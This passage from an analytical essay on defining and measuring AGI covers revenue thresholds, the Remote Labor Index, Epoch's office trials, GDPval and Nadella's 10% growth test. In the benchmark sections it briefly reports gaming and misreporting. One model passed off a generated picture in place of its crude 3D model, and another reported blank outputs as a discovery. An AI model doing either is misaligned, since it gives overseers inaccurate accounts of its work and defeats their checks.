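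AI companies face this kind of pressure. Foley quotes an analyst, David Berry, who sees customers moving towards several models from several suppliers, so that OpenAI "has to be the best of the best" to attract cloud providers. Much of what customers pay for an AI can also go to the firms that supply its computing power, depending on their contracts. Prior (2026) reported in the *Foreign Policy Journal* that Microsoft's annual filing shows 24.1 billion dollars of revenue from its dealings with OpenAI in the year to June 2026. The April amendment capped OpenAI's payments, which improved the company's prospects for profit without improving any model.

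Profit also depends on what the maker wants. A company can hold its profit down for years by charging little or by spending everything on research. In 2019 OpenAI wrote that it wanted the economic benefits of AGI to be "widely shared". If it had built AGI and offered it to everyone at cost, it would have achieved that aim and earned nothing towards the threshold. Such a system might still count under the word "ability", but someone would first have to decide what price and how much competition to assume.

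Fletcher and Khan add that a threshold changes both companies' incentives even if the technology stays the same, and that it may reward delay and vagueness about what the systems can do. Microsoft, for example, would have kept its rights for longer if nobody could show that OpenAI's systems had passed the threshold.

### Suleyman's million-dollar test

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind and later head of Microsoft AI, proposed a much smaller money-making test in *MIT Technology Review* in 2023. He suggested giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months, with very little human help. The AI would have to find a product people want, get a manufacturer to make it, negotiate terms and run the advertising.

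An AI that did this would have shown that it could pursue a goal for months, deal with strangers who have different interests, and recover when a plan failed. Few benchmarks test all three abilities together. The test also measures the AI's own abilities much more directly than the 100-billion-dollar threshold does, because a gain of 900,000 dollars is too small to require a dominant company or a famous brand.

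One success would prove little, though, because luck can produce it. A gambler who bets at fair odds until the money has either grown tenfold or run out succeeds one time in ten. If ten AIs each bet this way with 100,000 dollars, the chance that at least one would reach a million is 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Online retail differs from gambling, but a developer who ran many attempts and published the best one would have much the same problem. Three successes in three attempts announced beforehand would be far more convincing, since the gambler would manage that only once in a thousand tries.

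An examiner would also need to check how the AI made the money, because it could capture value without creating any by selling fake goods or misleading customers. The result depends on competition too. The first AI to spot a profitable product might pass easily, while a later copy of the same AI might fail because earlier copies had already competed the profit away. Failure in a crowded market would therefore be weak evidence that the AI lacked ability.

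Even a fair and repeatable pass would show ability in only one line of business. An AI could be good at selling kitchen gadgets but unable to audit accounts or teach children. Suleyman offered the test only as a sign of "artificial capable intelligence", a stage he placed before AGI. Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has a broader test. As Fletcher and Khan describe it, an AI passes Mann's "Economic Turing Test" for a job if it does the work and an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would call AI "transformative" once it could pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay.

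## AGI as a replacement for remote workers

Mann's Economic Turing Test compares an AI with a job applicant, as does the idea of the "drop-in remote worker". The term comes from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and means an AI that a firm could take on like a new employee who works from home. The AI would get an account on the firm's systems, read internal documents, message colleagues, use the same software and work alone on a large project for weeks.

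Aschenbrenner thought that the models of 2024 had much of the raw ability needed to replace remote workers. But they had no information about the firm they were working for, couldn't stay on one problem for long and could barely operate a computer. He compared them to a clever new hire who had walked in five minutes earlier. He expected developers to fix these problems within a few years, and firms to adopt the resulting workers quickly because doing so would require little change. Models can now operate computers. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can do chores such as filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar.

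An AI could meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter, which requires it to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, without being a drop-in remote worker. If an insurer spends two years rewriting its claims process so that software can run it, and the software then outperforms the claims handlers, that work counts towards the Charter's definition. A drop-in worker would have made the two-year rewrite unnecessary. The Charter's definition can also be met by adding up work from across the economy, whereas a remote worker has to do a whole job. In other ways the drop-in worker is an easier standard to meet, since it does no physical work and only has to be as good as an ordinary employee.

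In a 2025 podcast interview, Mann described a test in which an employer hires a worker for one to three months, decides whether to keep it, and only then learns that it is a machine. The employer sets the standard, so the decision takes in things that nobody thought to write down, such as whether colleagues could rely on the worker. Secrecy prevents bias against machines, but it is hard to arrange because remote employees appear on video calls, show their passports to the payroll department, and take much longer than an AI to write a long report. An AI would have to do things largely unrelated to the job, such as working slowly and lying well, to stay hidden.

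### How much work people can do remotely

Software without a body can pass Mann's test only for jobs that can be done entirely remotely. The usual estimate of their number comes from *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), which the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman wrote at the start of the pandemic. They used American survey data on what each occupation involves, and ruled out an occupation if, for example, its workers have to be outdoors every day or operating vehicles or equipment is very important to the work. The remaining occupations made up 37 per cent of American jobs and 46 per cent of wages, so they paid about 45 per cent more on average than the rest. The share of jobs was lower in poorer countries.

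Both figures are below half, so on this estimate an AI that could fill every remote job in the United States would still fall just short of Mann's threshold for "transformative" AI, which is half of all jobs weighted by pay. It would also fall short of the Charter's standard of "most" work, if physical work counts. But the estimate is too rough to establish that the AI would miss a threshold this close. It counts most teachers as able to work from home, which they did in 2020 with mixed results, and it leaves out the hours that nurses and site managers spend at a screen.

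Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, gives a third definition of AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. Mollick points out that this excludes most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. By this definition, Mollick considers Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, "almost" AGI, though a hospital, for example, might have no vacancy that the model could fill.

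### Tasks and jobs

Even a job that takes place entirely on a computer is more than the tasks in its description. Take an analyst's monthly report that has ten steps, from collecting the figures to sending the finished document, where each step builds on the one before. An AI does each step correctly 95 per cent of the time. If a mistake at one step makes mistakes at the others neither more nor less likely, the chance that the whole report is right is

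$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Four reports in ten therefore contain at least one mistake. To get 95 per cent of the reports right, the AI would have to do each step correctly about 99.5 per cent of the time.

The 60 per cent figure depends on how the mistakes are distributed across reports. If they were all in the same few reports, 95 per cent of reports would be right, but if no report had more than one mistake, only 50 per cent would be. A score for separate tasks doesn't measure this distribution.

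Human analysts make mistakes too, and they get by largely because they notice them. When a total looks too high, for example, they go back and find the column they added twice. If the AI noticed and fixed four out of five of its own mistakes, it would get 99 per cent of steps and about 90 per cent of whole reports right. Checking one's own work therefore matters a great deal in long jobs, although job descriptions rarely list it as a task.

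What workers learn on the job is just as easy to overlook. An analyst who gets the March report wrong hears about it and does April's differently. After a year, the analyst also knows which client dislikes surprises and which supplier's figures need checking, though probably nobody wrote this down. A model whose training has finished can use such lessons only if a person or other software stores them and includes them in its input.

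Someone also has to be accountable for the work. An accountant who signs a false statement can lose their licence, and an employee who keeps sending out wrong invoices can lose their job. An AI has no licence or job to lose, so a person has to take responsibility for its work and will usually want to check it first. Better models would make checking quicker, but the law may still require a human signature.

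An AI could eliminate jobs even if it couldn't do any one of them from start to finish. Suppose ten analysts each spend four days a week on work that an AI can do and one day on work that it can't. If the amount of work stays the same, two people could do what is left, and the other eight jobs would disappear. The firm would have to reorganize the ten jobs into two, which it wouldn't need to do with a drop-in worker. The absence of drop-in workers is therefore weak evidence that people's jobs are safe.

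### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on whole freelance projects, whereas most tests of AI at work use single tasks. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and the data company Scale AI assembled 240 projects, most of which clients had already paid for. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours there, and paid them about 41 dollars for each sample of past work. Each project consists of the brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished product, such as a floor plan, an animated advertisement or a 3D model of a ring. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost 633 dollars, but the medians were much lower, at 11.5 hours and 200 dollars.

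In Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, an AI gets a project's brief and files and works alone. Three evaluators then compare its product with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. *RLI* reports that the evaluators agree 94.4 per cent of the time. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass, and a project that is nearly good enough counts as a failure.

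In October 2025 the best system, an agent called Manus, passed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5 per cent. Scale AI analysed the early failures and found that 45.6 per cent were amateurish and 35.7 per cent were incomplete, such as a video that stopped too soon. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, logos and advertisements, report writing and data retrieval.

By July 2026 the record was about six times as high. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives rates of 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3 per cent for its Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5's rate had been 16.1 per cent earlier that month. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), says that American export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects, and that the rate would have been 14.6 per cent if Fable had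 failed all the others. These rates match 35 successes out of 218 and later 38 out of 240, so Fable probably passed three of the last 22 projects. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra came out later, and the best models of late 2026 may well do better.

Part of the rise came from better working conditions. In the original runs the AIs had a budget of 30 dollars per project. They also had only one hour to finish and little of the software they needed, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and, where the project required one, a powerful graphics chip. The Center for AI Safety also added a second AI that acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision, because the working AIs tended to overrate their own output. Better conditions can't explain the whole rise, since Claude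 Opus 4.5 already had a much longer time limit and more software and still passed under 4 per cent. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 worked under the July conditions and passed at most about half as many projects as Fable 5, though they had a budget of 50 dollars per project and Fable had 150.

The size of the budget also affects whether anyone would want to hire such a worker. If Fable 5 had spent its full 150 dollars every time, 100 attempts would have cost 15,000 dollars and produced about 16 acceptable products, at roughly 950 dollars each, compared with the 633 dollars the average freelancer charged. The true cost was lower, since most attempts finished within the budget, but a client would also have to pay somebody to pick out the 16 acceptable products. A client who gave Fable 5 only the kinds of project it does well would pay much less for each acceptable product.

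Mazeika and colleagues measure savings in a way that leaves these costs out. Their "autoflation" is the fall in the price of the whole set of projects when a client uses the cheaper successful worker for each:

$$1 - \frac{\sum \min(\text{human cost},\ \text{AI cost})}{\sum \text{human cost}}$$

The published measure of autoflation assumes that the client knows in advance which projects the AI can do. If the AI fails at a project, its cost counts as infinite, so the human price applies. Suppose three projects cost 200 dollars each when done by humans, and an AI can do one of them for 50 dollars. The set then costs 450 dollars instead of 600, and autoflation is 25 per cent. If the client has to try the AI on all three to find out which one it can do, the total is 550 dollars and the saving is 8 per cent.

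Researchers often describe a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can finish, measured by how long people take to do them. This works well for programming, but the Center for AI Safety unexpectedly found no such pattern on these projects. Success rates were flat or rose slightly with the time the freelancer had needed, whereas the ten-step example implies that longer jobs should fail more often. The AIs failed at some quick jobs, such as writing down the notes of a piece of music, but finished in minutes some work that takes a person hours. The kind of work probably matters so much here that it hides any effect of length.

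### Tasks from a real office

A freelancer's project comes with its instructions in one document, but most employees have to find out what their colleagues want. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own staff's work. Its researcher Anson Ho began in February 2026 with a few of his own tasks, and the AI failed them all. One task was to move a finished article from a shared document to two websites. The AI transferred some of the article but botched the footnotes. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, Ho gave AI a 50 per cent chance of completing the whole task by mid-2028. He added that he would not necessarily expect to lose his job if AI succeeded at his tasks.

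A larger trial followed in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and experiment design. Six models each got roughly what a new employee would get, including a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task without human help. This trial is closer to a test of the drop-in worker than the Remote Labor Index is, because the models had to gather some of the context themselves.

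The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts all of these tasks as failures, because a manager would have rejected each result or sent it back, so the average does not mean that the models could do about two-thirds of the work. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 65 per cent chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten about once in 75 attempts.

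The models did best at coding and data analysis and worst where they had to use judgement. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style to look at when it designed a chart, but it put in too much information for the chart to be readable. Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their word limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the blank answers as an important discovery about the models. A person might also set the limit too low, but a good researcher would have wondered why so many answers were blank.

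Epoch had dropped one further task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. The staff now partly automate that step. The 65 per cent average therefore leaves out work that the AI already does well enough. If Epoch keeps removing such tasks, the average could stay the same even as AI does more of the office's work.

In November, Epoch repeated the trial with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI ability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard for employees. Both trials covered one small organisation, whose staff wrote the tasks and set the standard. The models might have done better in an office with more routine work.

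### GDPval, APEX-Agents and Agents' Last Exam

Scores are much higher on GDPval, the benchmark of paid work that OpenAI left out of its launch materials for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI took the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP and picked 44 occupations in them that involve a lot of digital work. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in total. One task is to prepare a price quotation for a medical equipment buyer, and another is to answer a question about a government savings plan by email. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. Other experts compare the AI's result with a professional's and say which they prefer, or call it a tie.

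Brand and Burnham report that by February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60 per cent of these comparisons and tied 14 per cent. Wins and ties are usually added together, which gives a score of 74 per cent. The right benchmark for that score is 57 per cent, not 100, because two equally good professionals who tied 14 per cent of the time would each win 43 per cent. GPT-5.2 Pro was therefore already ahead of the professionals on these tasks. A score of 100 per cent is also the wrong benchmark for the Remote Labor Index, because a second competent freelancer would presumably fail to match the first on some projects.

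APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the recruitment company Mercor, has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, each of which takes an expert about two hours. An AI has to find what it needs among many files, some of which belong to other clients or half-finished projects, and another AI checks its answer against a list of facts. The best score in February 2026 was 30 per cent. By late September, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* showed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5 per cent, plus or minus 4.7 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 at 73.5 per cent. Mercor had released version 1.1 of the test in the meantime, so the February and September scores may not be strictly comparable. The best score on Mercor's separate accounting test was 61.8 per cent.

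Agents' Last Exam (ALE), a test for AIs that operate computers, sorts its tasks by difficulty. Machine Heart's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE’s Hardest Tier* reports that Fable 5, when it was new, passed none of the most difficult tasks. It could still have scored well on the rest, and several stronger models have come out since.

### Why the scores differ so much

| Test | Work | Average human time | Scoring | Best score |
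|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly visual | 29 hours | People accept or reject the whole project | 15.8 per cent (July 2026) |
| Epoch AI's trial | Tasks from one research organisation | Not given | Share of requirements met | 65 per cent (October 2026) |
| GDPval | Digital tasks from 44 occupations | 7 hours | Experts compare AI and human work | 74 per cent (February 2026) |
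| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law | 2 hours | An AI checks a list of facts | 75.5 per cent (September 2026) |

The dates in the table explain little of the variation in scores. In February 2026 the best scores were 4 per cent on the Remote Labor Index and 30 per cent on APEX-Agents, both by Claude Opus 4.6, and 74 per cent on GDPval.

The choice of tasks explains much more. Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index must be able to view or listen to each product in a web browser, which favours design, video and audio over other freelance work. Models are weaker at these than at the documents and spreadsheets that make up most of GDPval. Brand and Burnham also thought the longer projects helped explain the low scores, but the Center for AI Safety later found that length made no clear difference. The people who wrote the APEX-Agents tasks used AI to make them harder, so a score there may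 understate how well a model would do ordinary work at a bank.

People disagree about which tasks such a test should contain. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that fields should not be selected by their share of GDP or from a standard list of occupations, as they are in GDPval and Agents' Last Exam. They built a rival test of 206 tasks in fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and cybersecurity. This selection suits a buyer deciding whether an expensive model is worth the money, but it is a poor basis for judging whether AI can replace remote workers in general, because most of them don't work in those fields.

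Giving credit for partly finished work can change a score just as much. For the ten-step report, an examiner who gave credit for each correct step would award 95 per cent, while one who accepted only flawless reports would award 60. Epoch's trial gives credit for each requirement and the Remote Labor Index doesn't, so one can't infer from their scores of 65 and 15.8 per cent that Epoch's tasks were easier.

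Scores also depend on who judges the work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for its index and adjusted it until its pass rate for several older models was about right, at 3.3 per cent. The AI judge then passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, while human judges had passed 6.3 and 8.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to make a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic picture from it. Its 3D model was crude, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead of using the 3D model. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and look around, which AIs are still bad at. The judge on APEX-Agents has an easier task, since it mostly compares written answers with a list of facts. Its scores are probably less inflated, but the Center's results are a good reason to want human checks as well.

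The tools an AI is given can lower its benchmark score. The Remote Labor Index runs on Linux computers, where Photoshop and some common design programs don't work, so the AIs have to use free alternatives. APEX-Agents gave its models 79 tools to keep track of, and Brand and Burnham suspect the models would have done better with plain programming tools. A new employee in either situation would ask for different tools and might get them.

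About 5 per cent of GDPval's tasks assume a date that has since passed, which can help the models. For example, one task requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is much easier for a model that can look up what happened.

### What the tests leave out

High scores on all of these tests would show that AI could do a wide range of computer work once somebody had defined the task. In most of them, an AI receives complete instructions, works alone and hands in a result. Remote employees spend much of their time on the work that comes before and after such a task. They find out that the client wants something other than what the brief says, ask a colleague why last year's figures look odd, and change the plan when the budget shrinks. Fletcher and Khan similarly argue that most benchmarks use well-specified problems, whereas people often show their intelligence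 when goals conflict and information is missing.

The Remote Labor Index also excludes some kinds of remote work because they would be hard to judge. It leaves out customer service and tutoring, which require contact with clients, and search engine optimization, which takes months to show an effect. Its projects come from 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork. Salaried remote jobs, in which people stay for years and do many different things, resemble these projects even less than the excluded freelance work does.

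Brand and Burnham therefore expect AI systems with high scores to change office jobs more than replace them. People would do less of the work themselves and spend more time deciding what to delegate and checking the results, as many programmers already do. This assumes that AI will remain worse at those two tasks than at the work itself. Astra's blank answers and the AI judge's mistakes fit that assumption, but both are failures of particular models in 2026, and developers are working on them.

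None of these tests keeps an AI in one position for months, so they can't show whether it learns from its mistakes or earns its colleagues' trust. Mann's trial contract would come closer to showing this. An employer could run it without disguising the AI. The employer would give the AI and several new human employees the same kind of job for three months, and managers would assess written work without knowing whose it was. Because an AI that needs a full-time supervisor hasn't replaced a worker, the employer would also have to record how much time other people spent helping and correcting the AI and each new employee.

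## The claim that real AGI would raise growth to ten per cent

A three-month trial would show whether an AI could hold one job at one firm. In February 2025, Satya Nadella proposed a test that covers the whole economy and uses figures governments already publish. In the podcast interview *Satya Nadella — Microsoft’s AGI plan & quantum breakthrough*, Dwarkesh Patel points out that Microsoft's AI revenue, then 13 billion dollars a year, could grow tenfold in about four years, and asks what the company would do with so much machine intelligence. Nadella replied that the first thing to look for was GDP growth. He called AI companies' announcements of AGI milestones "nonsensical benchmark hacking", which means chasing a score instead of the ability it should measure. His own benchmark was "the world growing at 10%".

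### Ten, seven or five per cent

Nadella gave more than one figure. Just before he settled on 10 per cent for the world, he said that growth like that of the Industrial Revolution would mean "10%, 7%", and then 5 per cent after inflation for the developed world. He may have been thinking aloud. The 7 per cent may also have included inflation, in which case it would match the 5 per cent if inflation were 2 per cent.

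The test is demanding only if the 10 per cent excludes inflation. If inflation is included, the world is already close to passing, because the IMF's forecasts for 2026 imply nominal growth of about 8 per cent. Patel took the figure as real growth, and replied that it would add 10 trillion dollars a year to a world economy of roughly 100 trillion.

| Real growth per year | Years to double | Output after ten years, starting from 100 |
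|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 35 | 122 |
| 5 per cent | 14 | 163 |
| 7 per cent | 10 | 197 |
| 10 per cent | 7 | 259 |

Nadella also seemed to think that rich countries were not growing at all. He put their growth at 2 per cent and suggested that it would be zero after inflation, but the 2 per cent is already adjusted for inflation. Rich countries would therefore need about three more percentage points of growth to reach his 5 per cent, not five. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"* repeats his mistake as fact.

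### What Nadella said later

A month later he made the test stricter. In Madrona's *AI, Ambition, and a $3 Trillion Vision* (2025), a transcript of his talk at an investment firm's annual meeting, his "formula for when can we say AGI has arrived" is that the developed world is growing at 10 per cent, twice the rate he had set for rich countries in February. GeekWire (2025) compared the figure with American growth of 2.8 per cent in 2024.

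Nadella also explained why he looked at growth. If AI companies invest 100 billion dollars, they need to earn roughly 100 billion a year from it, and their customers will pay that only if those customers gain several times as much. He concluded that this couldn't happen without broad economic growth.

This is a good reason to expect some growth, but not 10 per cent. If customers gain five times what they pay, an investment of 100 billion dollars has to create 500 billion dollars of value a year, or 0.5 per cent of a world economy of 100 trillion. In the November 2025 interview *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, co-host Dylan Patel put the large cloud companies' investment for the following year at 500 billion dollars. On the same assumption, that would require 2.5 trillion dollars of value. If all of it entered GDP in a single year, it would raise world growth from about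 3 per cent to between 5 and 6 per cent.

In that November interview, Nadella was more patient. He said that the Industrial Revolution had taken about 70 years to produce visible economic growth, because firms had to change how they worked, and that AI might take 20 or 25. At Davos in January 2026, he again said that AI needed to bring benefits outside the technology industry. *Satya Nadella's biggest AI bubble warning yet* (Angelo, 2026) reports his view that if people talked only about technology firms, that would be a sign of a bubble.

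In June he said more bluntly that things would not "end well" if companies kept praising their models while the economy grew at 2 per cent, according to *Satya Nadella on Microsoft's OpenAI Deal, Xbox's Reset and the A.I. Economy* (2026), a transcript of the podcast Hard Fork. The accompanying summary again gives 10 per cent growth as his benchmark for AGI.

By November he was calling himself "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is a serious prospect. Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026) quotes a report from The Verge in which he says he meant AGI's effect on how the economy is organised. He worried that a single model with a monopoly could take over one industry after another, and even the government.

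Then, on 6 December, he published an essay called "The Two Frontiers of Intelligence". According to *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs* (Constantin, 2026), he thinks that existing models are capable enough for much everyday office work and that firms should ask how much intelligence each task is worth. *Microsoft's Nadella Questions AI Race* (Das, 2026) quotes his description of intelligence as "an input to economic growth, not a measure of it".

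### Microsoft's interest in the test

Microsoft benefits if people judge AI by how widely the economy uses it. The company rents out computing power and sells access to models from several developers, so it can profit from wide use even if a rival has the best model. The Decoder made a similar point about Nadella's remarks in February 2025. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* (June 2026), Nadella says that Microsoft does well whenever OpenAI does, partly because OpenAI is a large customer.

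He had another reason to favour a strict test in February 2025, when OpenAI's contract with Microsoft still had its AGI clause. A standard of 10 per cent growth would have made any declaration of AGI by OpenAI's board look absurd. This can't be the whole explanation, because he was still using the benchmark in June 2026, by which time the published terms no longer mentioned AGI.

Patel asked whether Microsoft should be investing 800 billion dollars instead of 80 billion if the world economy might soon grow by 10 per cent a year. Nadella answered that supply had to keep some relation to demand, and that he watched Microsoft's revenue from running AI models to see whether customers were getting value. He was therefore using 10 per cent growth as a standard for judging AI, and didn't say when he expected the economy to reach it.

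### Definition, sign or goal

The benchmark of 10 per cent growth could be a definition of AGI, a necessary sign that must appear if AGI exists, a sufficient sign that appears only if AGI exists, or a goal that matters more than AGI. The same growth figures lead to different conclusions depending on which meaning is used.

| Role of fast growth | If growth stays slow | If growth becomes fast |
|---|---|---|
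| Definition of AGI | There is no AGI | There is AGI |
| Necessary sign | There is no AGI | AGI is possible but unproven |
| Sufficient sign | AGI is possible but unproven | There is AGI |
| Goal | AI has not yet achieved what matters | The economy has achieved what matters, with or without AGI |

Defining AGI by growth gives strange results. The advanced economies grew by 6.1 per cent after inflation in 2021, more than the 5 per cent Nadella had asked for, but they were recovering from the pandemic, and nobody attributes that growth to AGI. Requiring fast growth to last for, say, ten years would rule out this case. But growth could also slow down once every firm had adopted AGI and the gains had all arrived. The machines would then stop counting as AGI even though they were still doing the same work.

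Patel argued that 10 per cent growth would be a sufficient sign of AGI. He put total human wages at about 60 trillion dollars a year and reasoned that an economy could add tens of trillions only if something like AGI automated or supplemented a great deal of labour. This is plausible for the developed world as a whole, which has never sustained 10 per cent growth, although China grew at about that rate for three decades without AGI. Reaching the 5 per cent threshold would be much weaker evidence, because Western Europe grew at nearly 5 per cent a year from 1950 to 1973, according to estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison.

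Nadella's "formula" from March 2025 is the best evidence that he meant 10 per cent growth as a definition of AGI, but he was describing when people could *say* that AGI had arrived, which may concern the evidence for AGI more than the meaning of the word. His other statements fit better with growth as a goal. Patel introduces the February interview by saying that Nadella doesn't believe in AGI but does believe in 10 per cent growth, which makes little sense if the two are the same thing. At the end of that interview, Nadella objected to defining AGI as the automation of all mental work, because people would keep finding new mental work to do. In November 2026, he feared a model powerful enough to take over the government while the rest of the economy collapsed, so he can hardly have thought that extremely capable AI always brings broad growth.

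The December 2026 essay also points towards the goal. If intelligence is an input to growth, an economy can have plenty of it and still grow slowly because it lacks something else, just as a bakery with flour but no oven can't make bread. Growth was ordinary when Nadella himself thought that models could already do much office work.

### The growth test, premise by premise

Other people can still use growth as a necessary sign of AGI, and this is the version that matters for claims such as Greg Brockman's "AGI era". Written out in full, the argument is:

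1. If AGI existed, firms would use it widely.
2. Wide use would raise output enormously.
3. GDP figures would record the rise.
4. GDP figures show no such rise.
5. Therefore AGI does not exist.

There is a good case for each of the first three premises. A firm that replaced expensive workers with cheap machines of equal ability would make a large profit, and its competitors would have to follow. Angelo reports Nadella's warning that big companies that change too slowly will lose to small ones that use AI well. AGI could also help firms adopt it by learning their software and procedures as a new employee does.

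AGI would add to the supply of labour, which by Patel's figures accounts for more than half of world income. Its makers could run as many copies as they had computers for, and the people it replaced could produce something else. GDP should rise if firms sell much more than before.

The conclusion depends on all three. AGI might exist but cost more to run than the workers it could replace. Cost can be a problem even for keen customers. Das reports that Uber used up its whole AI budget for 2026 after its engineers' use of Anthropic's Claude Code rose from 32 to 84 per cent in a month. The law might also require a human to answer for AGI's mistakes, which Nadella called perhaps the biggest limit on its use. Wide use might barely raise output if the displaced workers found nothing else to do. Or output might rise in forms that GDP largely misses, such as free advice.

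A few invented probabilities show how much the doubts add up. Let *p* be the probability that AGI exists, before anyone looks at the growth figures. Let *a* be the probability that firms would use AGI widely if it existed, *b* the probability that wide use would then raise output enormously, and *c* the probability that GDP would record the rise. Assume too that growth never rises this much without AGI. If the figures show no such rise, the probability that AGI exists becomes

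$$\frac{p(1-abc)}{1-p\,abc}$$

Someone who starts out 50 per cent confident that AGI has arrived, and is 95 per cent sure of each premise, should drop to about 12 per cent after seeing slow growth, so the growth test would provide strong evidence. If they are 80 per cent sure of each premise, they should drop to 33 per cent. If they are only 50 per cent sure of each, they should drop to 47 per cent, which means slow growth is almost no evidence for them.

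The first premise also needs a time limit, because firms take time to adopt a new technology widely. The premise has to be that they would do so within some number of years, *T*. Slow growth now would then show only that AGI didn't exist *T* years ago. Nobody disputes that AGI didn't exist in 2006, which is all the 2026 figures show if *T* is 20, the low end of what Nadella suggested in November 2025. If *T* is 70, the number of years he gave for the Industrial Revolution, the
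 figures show only that it didn't exist in 1956.

A supporter of the test could reasonably reply that growth would begin to rise long before every firm had adopted AGI, but the early rise might be small. American growth varied between 2.1 and 2.9 per cent from 2022 to 2025, so an extra half a percentage point from AI would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The test would become useful sooner if AGI spread within two or three years, as it might if firms could take it on like a remote employee.

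The time limit makes the test nearly worthless for a very new system. GPT-6 Astra came out less than a month before the end of the third quarter of 2026, the last quarter covered by the latest American GDP figures. If the chance of wide use that quickly was 5 per cent, and the other two premises each have a probability of 80 per cent, then seeing no rise in growth lowers the probability of AGI only from 50 per cent to 49 per cent. Brockman may well have been wrong about AGI, but the GDP figures are very weak evidence that he was.

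### Growth in the Industrial Revolution

Nadella took his threshold from the Industrial Revolution. He told Madrona's audience that growth may have peaked at 10 per cent then. Britain, where the Industrial Revolution began, grew far more slowly. In *British Economic Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (1985), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that British output rose by 0.7 per cent a year from 1760 to 1780, 1.3 per cent from 1780 to 1801, and 2.0 per cent from 1801 to 1831. The population was also growing fast, so output per person rose by only about 0.5 per cent a year even in the last period.

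Estimates for this period are uncertain because historians have to reconstruct GDP from records such as taxes, trade and wages. An older study by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, *British Economic Growth, 1688–1959* (1962), gave higher figures, of about 2 per cent a year for 1780 to 1801 and 3 per cent for 1801 to 1831. Their highest figure is still less than a third of Nadella's threshold.

At Crafts' growth rates, British output became about 2.7 times as large between 1760 and 1831. An economy growing at 10 per cent a year would expand that much in ten and a half years, and over the full 71 years it would become nearly 870 times as large.

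Some industries did grow as fast as Nadella imagined. Crafts' figures show cotton output rising by almost 13 per cent a year in the 1780s. But cotton was then a small part of the economy, and most people worked on farms, in households or in trades that had hardly changed, so its rapid growth barely showed in national output.

The Industrial Revolution would therefore have failed a 10 per cent test. An observer in 1800 who applied the test would have seen growth of little more than 1 per cent and concluded that the new machines were unremarkable. This is a serious problem for the claim that any technology on the scale of the Industrial Revolution must bring growth of 10 per cent.

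One way to defend the 10 per cent figure is to drop the comparison with steam. Unlike a steam engine, AGI could do a lawyer's work and design a better version of itself, so it might raise growth much more than steam did. The case for 10 per cent would then have to come from economic theory, since British history doesn't support it.

The other way is to keep the comparison with the Industrial Revolution and change the threshold. Britain's growth rate at the time would be too low, because the rich economies already grow at about 2 per cent a year and would pass without any AI. Britain's growth was remarkable for its acceleration. The rate nearly tripled between 1760–80 and 1801–31, and a similar change today would take the advanced economies from 1.9 per cent to a little over 5, close to the lowest of Nadella's thresholds. But Britain took almost half a century to accelerate that much. At that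 pace, an AGI built in 2026 would raise growth to 5 per cent in the early 2070s, or around 2050 if AI spreads as quickly as Nadella hopes.

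## How long AI takes to spread through an economy

The growth test assumes that firms would soon use AGI widely. Economists had a similar argument about computers in the 1980s, when productivity was growing unusually slowly even though American firms had been buying computers for decades.

### Solow and the computer age

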